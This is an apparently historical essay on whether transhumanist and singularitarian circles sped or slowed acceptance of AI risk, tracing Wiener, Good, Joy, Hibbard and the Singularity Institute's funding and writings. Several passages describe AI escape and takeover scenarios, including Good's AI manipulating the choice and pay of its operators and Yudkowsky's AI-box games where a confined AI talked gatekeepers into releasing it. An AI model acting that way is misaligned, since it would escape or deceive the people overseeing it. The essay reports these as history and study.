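# Did Its Singularitarian Origins Help or Delay the Acceptance of AI Risk?

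## The two claims and what would count as evidence

AI risk is the danger that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and cause catastrophe or extinction. Computing pioneers warned of it in the 1950s and 1960s, but the first organization devoted to it wasn't founded until 2000. That organization came out of transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. As late as 2005, most people with a sustained concern about AI risk belonged to a small transhumanist circle or argued with its members online.

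Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories, the field's most cited researchers and some heads of government now share a worry about AI that began among singularitarians. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post on LessWrong, the main site of the rationalist community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, urges readers to stop talking as if the worry were a fringe one. People who have watched this change disagree about how the worry's origins affected its timing. Some think they made a serious problem look like a fringe belief and delayed its acceptance by years (the stigma claim). Others think nobody but the singularitarians would have kept attention on the problem (the carrier claim).

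### Transhumanists, Extropians and singularitarians

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a participant, told the movement's story in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Modern transhumanism grew out of scattered groups of the 1970s and 1980s with interests such as life extension, space colonization and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Cryonics had the worst reputation because two early organizations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute ("extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy). The Extropians professed "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and their early politics were libertarian. Their email list probably mattered more than their conferences. Bostrom admits that such online discussion varied in quality,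 but says the best of it was ahead of anything in books or journals.

In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to build an "academically respectable" transhumanism without the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier gatherings. So some transhumanists were already trying to repair the movement's image before any organization for AI risk existed.

Only some transhumanists expected a singularity, a predicted point at which technology, above all AI, transforms human life in ways that cannot be forecast, and not all of those were singularitarians. The word at first covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity was coming. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to bring it about, so predicting a singularity is not enough.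 Later writers have often dropped this distinction. For example, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a magazine article about an acronym for a group of Silicon Valley beliefs, defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.

In this text, Yudkowsky insists that the singularity is a natural event, something that happens when people press a button, not when they chant a spell. He asks anyone with religious hopes for it to keep fairly quiet about them, because going public would attract "loonies" and he wanted to keep the word clean. Yet under the heading "Apotheosis", he offers the prospect of endless growth and life without end. Readers in 2000 found his warning in that same passage, where he concedes that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms.

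### What "singularity" means

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, according to Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's examination of the idea. Vinge's 1993 essay and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* spread it. By then it covered several different predictions, which Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, sorted out:

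- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's version. Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. In the strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI in advance.
- **The event horizon**, Vinge's version. Minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because predicting what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart.
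- **The intelligence explosion**, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines still. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The moderate forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, extending a Kurzweil curve to 2099 means predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable and assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research. Yudkowsky complained of a further meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism". He meant the impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some nerds expect a huge unspecified event and that the whole thing is "geek religion".

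The mathematical connotation of "singularity" comes from a related argument about speed. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and computers do the work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed but may still allow an enormous increase. He uses "singularity" only for Good's mechanism, whether or not speed becomes infinite.

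Most of this is unnecessary to the case for AI risk. A person can think Kurzweil's dates absurd and immortality unlikely, and still worry about losing control of a machine smarter than its makers. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has also been used separately from Vinge's word "singularity". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses it for feedback loops in AI development, and distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive from ones that also need better chips or more chip production.

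### The claims at full strength

The best case for the stigma claim is that AI researchers avoided the argument because of who was making it. Good had published the essentials by 1965, and they don't depend on cryonics or immortality. But for years the people who pressed the argument hardest came from circles that talked about those things too. AI researchers were best placed to work on the problem, but they had careers to protect and could see whom they would be associated with. Most stayed away, and technical work that might have started in the 1990s started much later. If that is what happened, the same argument should be better received from a different speaker, or from the same speaker in plainer words. Some researchers should agree in private but say nothing in public. A change of name or spokesman should win support even in years when AI makes little progress.

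Some testimony fits the stigma claim. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander collected statements from ten respected living researchers. One of them, Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, introduced his interest in the singularity by saying he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Another, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public privately thought the issue serious. But Alexander's list also contains evidence against the stigma claim. David McAllester, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber all talked openly about superhuman AI or an intelligence explosion while holding distinguished posts. The list can't show how many others kept silent, because it includes only people who spoke.

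The carrier claim rests on what happened to Good's article. Chalmers observes that it went largely unappreciated even though Good was eminent. Later discussion took place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organized by the Singularity Institute. Good had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, so a lack of respectability can hardly explain the neglect. He had no successors to continue the work. The study of a danger that seems decades away, with no grants and no journal, will attract mainly people who already find superhuman machines plausible and don't mind looking strange. In the 1990s, many such people were on the Extropians' list. The argument is that without them, there would have been no developed body of thought, no trained researchers and few willing donors when AI began to advance quickly.

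Chalmers's own history is a small piece of evidence for the carrier claim. The ideas had interested him since his student days, but an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, spurred him to think further about them. If the carrier claim is right, a book, a meeting or a person from these communities should also have influenced many later converts, and warnings from eminent people with no organization behind them should not have been followed up. Frequent independent discovery would count against the claim. Turing and Good reached the ideas without any transhumanist's help, which shows that others could have done so too, but not that they would have kept working on them.

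Both claims can be true. A conference with "singularity" in its title might attract an investor who grew up on science fiction and also put off a professor. Or the communities may have been indispensable at first and a burden later, in which case the question is when somebody more respectable could have taken over.

The capability claim, a rival to both, is that acceptance followed progress in AI, whoever gave the warnings. In 2010 Chalmers, who took the argument seriously, wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. A researcher who shared that estimate had an ordinary reason to work on something else. Alexander's summary of the sceptics of 2015 also supports the capability claim. They kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic, and neither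 objection concerns transhumanism.

If the capability claim is right, acceptance should jump after striking new systems appear, even among people with no connection to the old circles, and converts should cite what those systems did as their reason. A warning that failed in 2005 should succeed later when the same person repeats it in the same words. The claim has more difficulty explaining why people accepted a particular account of the danger, because better machines can lead an audience to look for an account but don't provide one.

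### How company affects an idea

The simplest mechanism behind the stigma claim is association. A listener who has a low opinion of a speaker, or of the speaker's other beliefs, applies it to the speaker's present claim too. The science journalist John Horgan opens Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* with clever people who believe things he finds "preposterous". His examples are the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, and Yudkowsky. Horgan makes this comparison before any argument about machines, although he then lets Yudkowsky explain himself.

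Professions have stronger motives than a lone journalist. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used "boundary-work" to mean scientists' efforts to build a public image of science by contrasting it favourably with something else. This gains them authority and jobs, denies both to "pseudoscientists", and protects their research from political interference. His main example is the physicist John Tyndall, who had to separate science from both religion and practical engineering in Victorian England, where scientific posts were scarce. In the 1870s Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for a single hospital and observers would compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran it, but the dispute over it was about who had the right to explain disease. Gieryn argues that the boundary moves, with scientists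 presenting their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best excludes their current rival.

AI researchers faced with predictions of doom had reasons of this kind to draw a boundary around their field, since outsiders were speaking for it and some might ask governments to restrict it. A *Popular Science* article that Alexander quotes draws such a boundary between speculators like Elon Musk and genuine AI researchers, "people who grapple with making systems that work at all". Because a journalist wrote it, the article is only indirect evidence of what the profession was doing.

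Nanotechnology offers a close parallel. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* was a favourite of the same milieu, foresaw "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule. Bostrom's history describes how nanotechnology became a field with billions in funding while its mainstream sought to distance itself from Drexler. This looks like textbook boundary work, though there was also a technical dispute. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued on chemical grounds that assemblers were impossible. (Bostrom, a sympathizer, thought no published critique had found a serious flaw.) A scientist can hold a technical objection and also want funders to stop confusing two fields, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

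The mechanism that links stigma to eventual acceptance is the respectability cascade, which Alexander described in a 2019 essay and again in a May 2021 post. When a view is fairly common but taboo, only people with no standing to lose will voice it at first. Everyone attacks them, but they survive, which encourages slightly more respectable people to speak, until the taboo has mostly gone. Alexander's examples are atheism and gay rights. *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* describes the reverse process, in which a word picks up a faintly bad connotation, careful people stop using it, and its remaining users come to seem worse still. The word "singularity" could have become less respectable in this way while worry about AI became more so.

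Alexander's account fits a cascade. In 2007, he recalls, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk had voiced concern, people replied that no real experts believed in it. Alexander is a partisan paraphrasing unnamed opponents, and his story could mean either that sceptics kept changing their demands or that they were reasonably asking for the opinion of people who knew the subject. The order and timing of conversions are a better test. In a cascade, each rank of speaker makes it easier for the next to voice concern, whereas a breakthrough in AI should move people of every rank at about the same time.

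### Company or merits, and whose acceptance

Somebody who disputes a premise, for instance that machine intelligence can keep improving itself, rejects AI risk on its merits, while somebody whose verdict would change if only the speaker changed rejects it because of the people associated with it. Distrusting a source after a failed prediction falls between the two. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and none came. For a busy outsider, trusting the source less after that is a reasonable use of evidence, though not quite fair, since the date was never part of the argument.

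Clean comparisons are rare because the speaker, the wording, the organization and the state of AI tend to change together. In his review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Alexander was impressed that a famous professor had made the danger "not sound weird", whereas Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* had taken a precarious position. This is what we would expect if the stigma claim were true. But Russell also wrote more calmly and accessibly, and his book appeared in 2019, five years after Bostrom's, when AI had advanced considerably.

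Acceptance also means different things for different audiences. AI researchers accept the risk when they publish on it under their own names and their professional bodies treat it as a normal subject. Donors accept it when they fund work on it. The signs are more ambiguous for company founders, who can believe in the danger and build the systems anyway. DeepMind's founders, for example, made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google. Governments show acceptance through laws and agencies more than through speeches. The public accepts the risk when concern about it affects what people want done, which requires more than agreeing with a pollster.

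The main dates are these:

- **1960–1965:** The mathematician Norbert Wiener, then Good, publish early warnings.
- **1983:** Vinge gives the singularity its name.
- **1988–1992:** More and Morrow launch *Extropy* and found the Extropy Institute.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute.
- **2008–2009:** The AI researchers' professional society, the AAAI, convenes a panel on long-term AI futures.
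- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** A conference in Puerto Rico brings leading AI researchers together with people worried about the risk.
- **2016:** Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker and former sceptic, makes AI risk a priority.
- **2022–2026:** Leading deep-learning researchers, company heads and governments take up the concern.

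## Warnings with no organization behind them, 1960 to 2001

If the carrier claim is right, nobody followed up early warnings from eminent outsiders. Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good, Bill Joy and Bill Hibbard come closest to being test cases. They spoke to different audiences, and they weren't all as independent of the transhumanists as a test requires.

### Wiener and the checkers program

Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, had coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was well known outside universities, and around 1950 a writer for Time called him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. In those years he usually warned that automatic factories might arrive too quickly.

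A decade later, Wiener (1960) raised a broader worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from his lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His evidence was a type of checkers program, developed at IBM, that reviewed past games and changed how heavily it weighted each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

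Wiener saw two dangers in this. The first was that a machine may act faster than its operators can follow, so they may not know to switch it off until the damage is done. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because they can't feel where their limbs are. The second was that a machine may follow its instructions too literally. A bottle factory told to maximize output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell, and a machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it starts need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

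Most of these examples don't need a machine cleverer than people, and Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. But he also revived the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind. He thought this came nearer as machines improved, because people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

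According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, reporters treated Wiener as a better-educated version of Butler. The AI profession's response came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program. *Science* published his reply that September, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes part of it. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, and any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them. He argued that to think otherwise was to believe in magic or to deny that people have wills of their own.

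This doesn't answer the bottle factory example, in which the machine has only the purpose its owner gave it and ruins him by carrying it out. It does resemble the boundary work Gieryn described, with Samuel putting engineering on one side and magic on the other. Samuel (1981), commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an earlier paper of Wiener's, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Transhumanist associations can't explain this dismissal of Wiener. AI researchers were already dismissing such fears as irrational before there were any singularitarians, so the stigma claim can be at most that the singularitarians made matters worse.

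In February 1964 *U.S. News & World Report* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand over people. He answered, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that there was definitely such a danger and that its root was intellectual laziness. He died the next month. That October Burck (1964) published a long, mostly reassuring survey in *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel told him that a machine as complex as the brain might in theory act independently of people, but that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck also discussed two academics who feared that people would hand important decisions to computers. He concluded that because somebody had given the warnings, people were unlikely to overlook them.

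No research post or programme on the control of intelligent machines followed Wiener's article, and he hadn't asked for one. He ended the article by urging scientists to use their imagination to foresee where new powers might lead. This was good advice, but it didn't give graduate students a specific problem to work on.

Some writers nevertheless see Wiener as the start of a tradition. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces present-day concern about existential risk back to early cybernetics, and Freethink wrote that there is "no doubt" that Wiener influenced his successors. His warnings do resemble later ones, but that doesn't show that later writers got their ideas from him. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of significant early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. It starts with Butler in 1863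 and includes Turing, Good, Vinge and several novelists, but not Wiener. Muehlhauser called the list incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that the singularitarians reached similar conclusions mainly without Wiener's influence.

### Good's request for an association

Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion begins by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The article wasn't mainly a warning, although it is the usual example of one that nobody heeded. The danger appears in a condition at the end of its most famous sentence, which calls such a machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Many who quote the sentence leave the condition out. Even *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an academic history of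 the subject, describes it as no more than a hint of the risks.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat connects Good's hope that a cleverer machine might help with the nuclear arms race to his wartime codebreaking, when machines had helped defeat a mortal enemy. Good became a professor at Virginia Tech in 1967, on a higher salary than the university's president. He had already presented his ideas to specialists. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he wrote that his article grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, including one in the AI sessions of an electrical engineers' meeting.

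In 1970 Good came closer to giving a warning. Muehlhauser quotes his argument that being ready to cut the power wouldn't be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who didn't fear losing their jobs, and finally replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to pay attention to the machine's motivation. Good hoped to see safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980 and wrote that "an association for considering it should be started". This is the best single piece of evidence for the carrier claim, because an eminent man identified the missing organization and thirty years passed before anyone founded one devoted to the problem. But Good didn't start one either, although he had a secure chair and a good income, and he remained chiefly a statistician.

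Good gave his clearest warning in 1998, in a short autobiography written to accompany an award from a society of computer engineers. He wrote that he suspected "survival" in his old opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony. Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant years later, thinks she was probably the only other person who had known of it until then.

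### Joy and the people who alarmed him

Joy had the largest audience of the four. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause human extinction because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He thought computers might match human intelligence by about 2030 and that a robot species could follow soon after.

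Joy was not an outsider for the purposes of this test. By his own account, his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy had considered sentient robots science fiction until Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were near. He then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity. His ideas about nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler, and in 1989 he had spoken at the first conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute. Joy took his forecast from Kurzweil but rejected the immortality Kurzweil looked forward to. His essay therefore shows these circles carrying an idea to a prominent technologist, which somewhat supports the carrier claim, though not in the way a failed warning from an outsider would.

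Joy's story also contains a small example of the capability claim. After the 1989 conference, physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical. This "radically changed" his opinion of what engineers could build, and he went back to Drexler's book and found a section on dangers that he had largely forgotten.

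Joy's essay drew a lot of attention. In a reply published that July, Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, mentioned the "buzz", an interview on CNN and several appearances at Aspen Institute forums. So Joy's unusual sources didn't keep him from reaching the public or his peers in the industry, but agreement was harder to get. Joy complained that people who knew about the dangers told him they were nothing new and that universities were full of bioethicists studying them. The computer designer Danny Hillis, when Joy told him his worries, replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

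Unlike Wiener, Joy looked for an institution to take up the subject. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences do so as an extension of its work with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. He wanted "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, enforced by inspections like those for biological weapons. This gave AI researchers who agreed with him a reason to stop some work, but no new problem to solve. Joy went on working on software, joined a venture capital firm in 2005, and did not found any of the organizations that later worked on AI risk.

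### Hibbard's longer effort

Hibbard was the least famous of the four and the most persistent. He worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on software for displaying scientific data such as weather simulations. In 2001 he published an article called "Super-intelligent machines" in *Computer Graphics*, the newsletter of a professional society, and in 2002 a book with the same title. He proposed that simple machines learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, and that designers then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive. He also wanted governments to regulate the technology.

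No programme formed around Hibbard at Wisconsin. Yudkowsky engaged with him most, objecting that a machine built this way might fill space with tiny smiling faces, since those would satisfy what it had learned. Hibbard in turn criticized the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. He kept publishing, and in 2012 one of his papers won an AI safety prize sponsored by the Institute. His case shows that one person could work on the problem for a decade without an organization of his own, although his critics and his prize came from the singularitarians.

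### A missing organization or weak machines

The carrier claim fits the outcome of these cases, but they had more in common than the lack of an organization. Wiener proposed no research, Good wanted the machine built soon, and Joy wanted work to stop, so a donor persuaded by any of them would have struggled to find a project to fund. An organization might have turned the worry into research problems, or it might only have held meetings.

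Forecasts from the 1960s and early 1970s don't support the view that researchers thought human-level AI was remote. Defenders of the capability claim would need a different reason for saying that AI was too primitive for anyone to act. Muehlhauser (2016), who by then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the history of such forecasts. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. Most respondents therefore expected roughly the machines Good had asked people to prepare for to exist within 50 years, but there was still no association.

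The reply is stronger for the years after about 1973. Early methods had failed outside simplified problems, funders cut back, and researchers learned to avoid grand predictions. In 1962 Good had guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's. AI researchers also worried about their reputation. In 1976 one of them, Drew McDermott, wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". They had little reason to take up a more speculative subject, whoever proposed it.

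Another version of the capability claim is consistent with the optimism of the 1960s. Whatever researchers expected, they had no dangerous machine to examine. In 1964 no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, and Wiener and Samuel were arguing about checkers. Nuclear physicists had already seen Hiroshima when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put its Doomsday Clock on the cover in 1947 and when the Pugwash meetings began in 1957. Joy thought Pugwash began about 15 years too late. If experts usually organize only after a danger has become visible, the silence about AI needs no special explanation.

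However, weak machines can't have made sustained work impossible, because the Singularity Institute started in 2000, when AI was still weak, and kept going. Its example suggests that both claims could be true, since an organization could keep a few people working on the problem even while weak machines kept most others away.

### Why "nobody else would have" doesn't follow

Several writers had raised the idea by the mid-1970s. Besides Turing and Good, Muehlhauser's timeline includes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that rivalry between nations would lead them to hand their decisions to machines, and Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant. So the carrier claim is more plausible if it means that singularitarians kept the idea alive than if it means they discovered it.

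Even there, a run of failures is weak evidence about the next attempt. Suppose that each year there was a 3% chance that someone outside the singularitarian circle would found a lasting effort on AI risk. There would then be about a 30% chance of no such effort in the forty years from 1960 to 2000, so its absence would be unremarkable, and a 37% chance of at least one in the fifteen years from 2000 to 2015. If the yearly chance were 7%, forty years without one would be unlucky (about one chance in eighteen), and the chance of at least one between 2000 and 2015 would be about two in three. These percentages are invented, but they show that the same record is compatible with very different chances that an outsider would have founded a lasting effort by 2015.

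The yearly chance wouldn't have stayed constant either. Computers became far more powerful, and after 2012 neural networks improved quickly, which gave outsiders reasons for concern that nobody had in 1970. The choice of cases also adds bias. Wiener, Good and Joy are famous as people whose warnings led nowhere. If one of them had founded a lasting institute, historians would treat him as the founder of the field instead of listing him among the failures.

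After 2000, we can no longer see what worried people would have done without the singularitarians, because the Singularity Institute was there for them to find. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several bodies that started in 2013 and 2014, among them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, helped to found both. We'd expect this both if nobody else would have acted and if others were ready to act but met the singularitarians first. A leading AI researcher who reached the subject mainly through his own work and had the standing to persuade colleagues would be a better test. The strongest candidate is Stuart Russell, who later took up Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine.

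## What the Singularity Institute built, 2000 to 2012

In 1970 Good asked for an association to consider how people could control ultraintelligent machines. One finally appeared on July 27, 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia, but its founders were in a hurry to build such a machine. The Atkinses funded the institute, and Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had no degree, came up with the plan.

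### From hastening a singularity to surviving one

Yudkowsky's plan predated the institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998 and launched a mailing list for singularitarians in 1999. On New Year's Day 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to that list, the Extropians' list and a third. The institute began developing its own programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and abandoned it in 2003.

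From early on, the institute treated safety as part of building AI. Its first tax filing gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute published in June 2001, described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", and how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's.

Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realized that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily follow human morality. This undercut the case for building one quickly, which assumed that smarter minds would also be kinder and that waiting would therefore do only harm. Without that assumption, the first project to succeed could kill everyone.

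The official purpose changed more slowly. From 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to foster a community of researchers. In 2010 the institute added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology, but it still meant to build the AI. Karnofsky (2011), who was interviewing its staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded their view that the mission was ultimately to get friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. The institute had first wanted a singularity soon, and now wanted to reach it before anyone careless did. The staff thought that with the right groundwork and team, the project might cost several million dollars a year.

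An outsider could easily have been confused about which of these the institute wanted. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source effort to build a general AI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and that October published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". AI researchers who kept away from the institute may have been put off by its transhumanism, but they could also have wondered whether it knew what it was doing.

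### Money, staff and donors

The institute stayed very small for most of this period. Brandon Reinhart, in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to donate. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has the figures from 2010 onwards. Together with Karnofsky's interview, they give this picture:

| Year | Money | Also on record |
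|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | About $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004 | Research grants to Yudkowsky |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three large donors | A conference that cost about $102,000 |
| 2009 | Receipts of $632,000 | Theft of $119,000 by two former employees |
| 2010 | Revenue $915,000, expenses $645,000 | First surplus from the conference |
| 2011 | Revenue $946,000, expenses $956,000 | Four full-time salaries in February |
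| 2012 | Revenue $1,634,000, expenses $1,314,000 | $332,000 of the revenue from selling assets |

In early 2011 the institute's four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, and Yudkowsky earned the most. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. From 2010 to 2012 the institute spent about $2.9 million in total. Many universities and foundations could have afforded that, so cost can't explain why so few others took up AI risk.

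Reinhart had expected to find many small donors but found a few rich ones. The most important was the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and he then joined the board of advisors. He gave $125,000 in 2007. The staff told Karnofsky that he had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year, or between a third and a half. The institute therefore depended on Thiel's continued interest, which lasted until 2015.

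Reinhart is a good example of the smaller supporters. He belonged to Alcor, a cryonics organization, and ended his review by deciding to give more than he had pledged. He described AI risk as a problem that "currently only has strong traction with 'our kind'". This fits the carrier claim, since the people who paid for the work already found such ideas natural. It fits the stigma claim equally well if other donors stayed away because they didn't want to be associated with those people.

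### The argument in writing

Good's article had contained a paragraph or two on the danger, which the institute expanded into a literature. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In 2005 he wrote two chapters, one of them about AI, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, covered the safety of AI as it approaches human intelligence and the question of when an AI would itself deserve moral consideration. The institute also acknowledged its debt to Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began with his 1965 argument and gave the institute's aim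 as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky also tried to persuade people by experiment. Some people thought that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it sealed in a computer and only talked to it. In 2002 and 2005 he played such an AI in three conversations, each with a different volunteer as the gatekeeper who could let it out, and all three did. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could check what had persuaded them. The third gatekeeper, Carl Shulman, later wrote papers with the institute.

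In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson was sceptical, so the institute's central premise did get sustained criticism from a capable opponent. The institute later published the exchange as a book of more than 700 pages. Its postscript opens with two essays on cryonics, which both men favoured. Hanson's is titled "We Agree: Get Froze". An AI researcher who opened the book to see the case for a fast intelligence explosion would also have found this endorsement of cryonics, which was unnecessary to the argument about AI.

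Most of this writing went to audiences other than AI researchers. Reinhart's review lists ten papers and talks by the institute's people in 2009. Four went to conferences on computing and philosophy, four were talks at the institute's own conference, one was an invited talk on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute, and one was a mathematical paper by a visiting fellow. None went to a leading AI conference. By early 2011 the staff were trying to correct this, and told Karnofsky they wanted to publish in academic journals, partly for the prestige.

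### The textbook

Nevertheless, the argument reached the field's standard textbook. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, cites Yudkowsky's chapter and discusses Friendly AI by name. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a blog post the institute published after renaming itself MIRI, quotes the textbook at length and says that 1,200 universities used it.

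Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to five familiar worries, such as lost jobs and the loss of accountability. They then spent three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. They described three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates.
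- Its designers may give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimize human suffering might conclude that the surest way is to have no humans.
- Its learning may turn it into something nobody intended. They called this the most serious of the three and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

For the third danger they turned to Yudkowsky. On their account, he held that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognizing that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They added that fixed goals would not work, because an AI built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that may revise its goals could reason its way to something worse, for example by deciding that human brains are as primitive to it as insect brains are to people.

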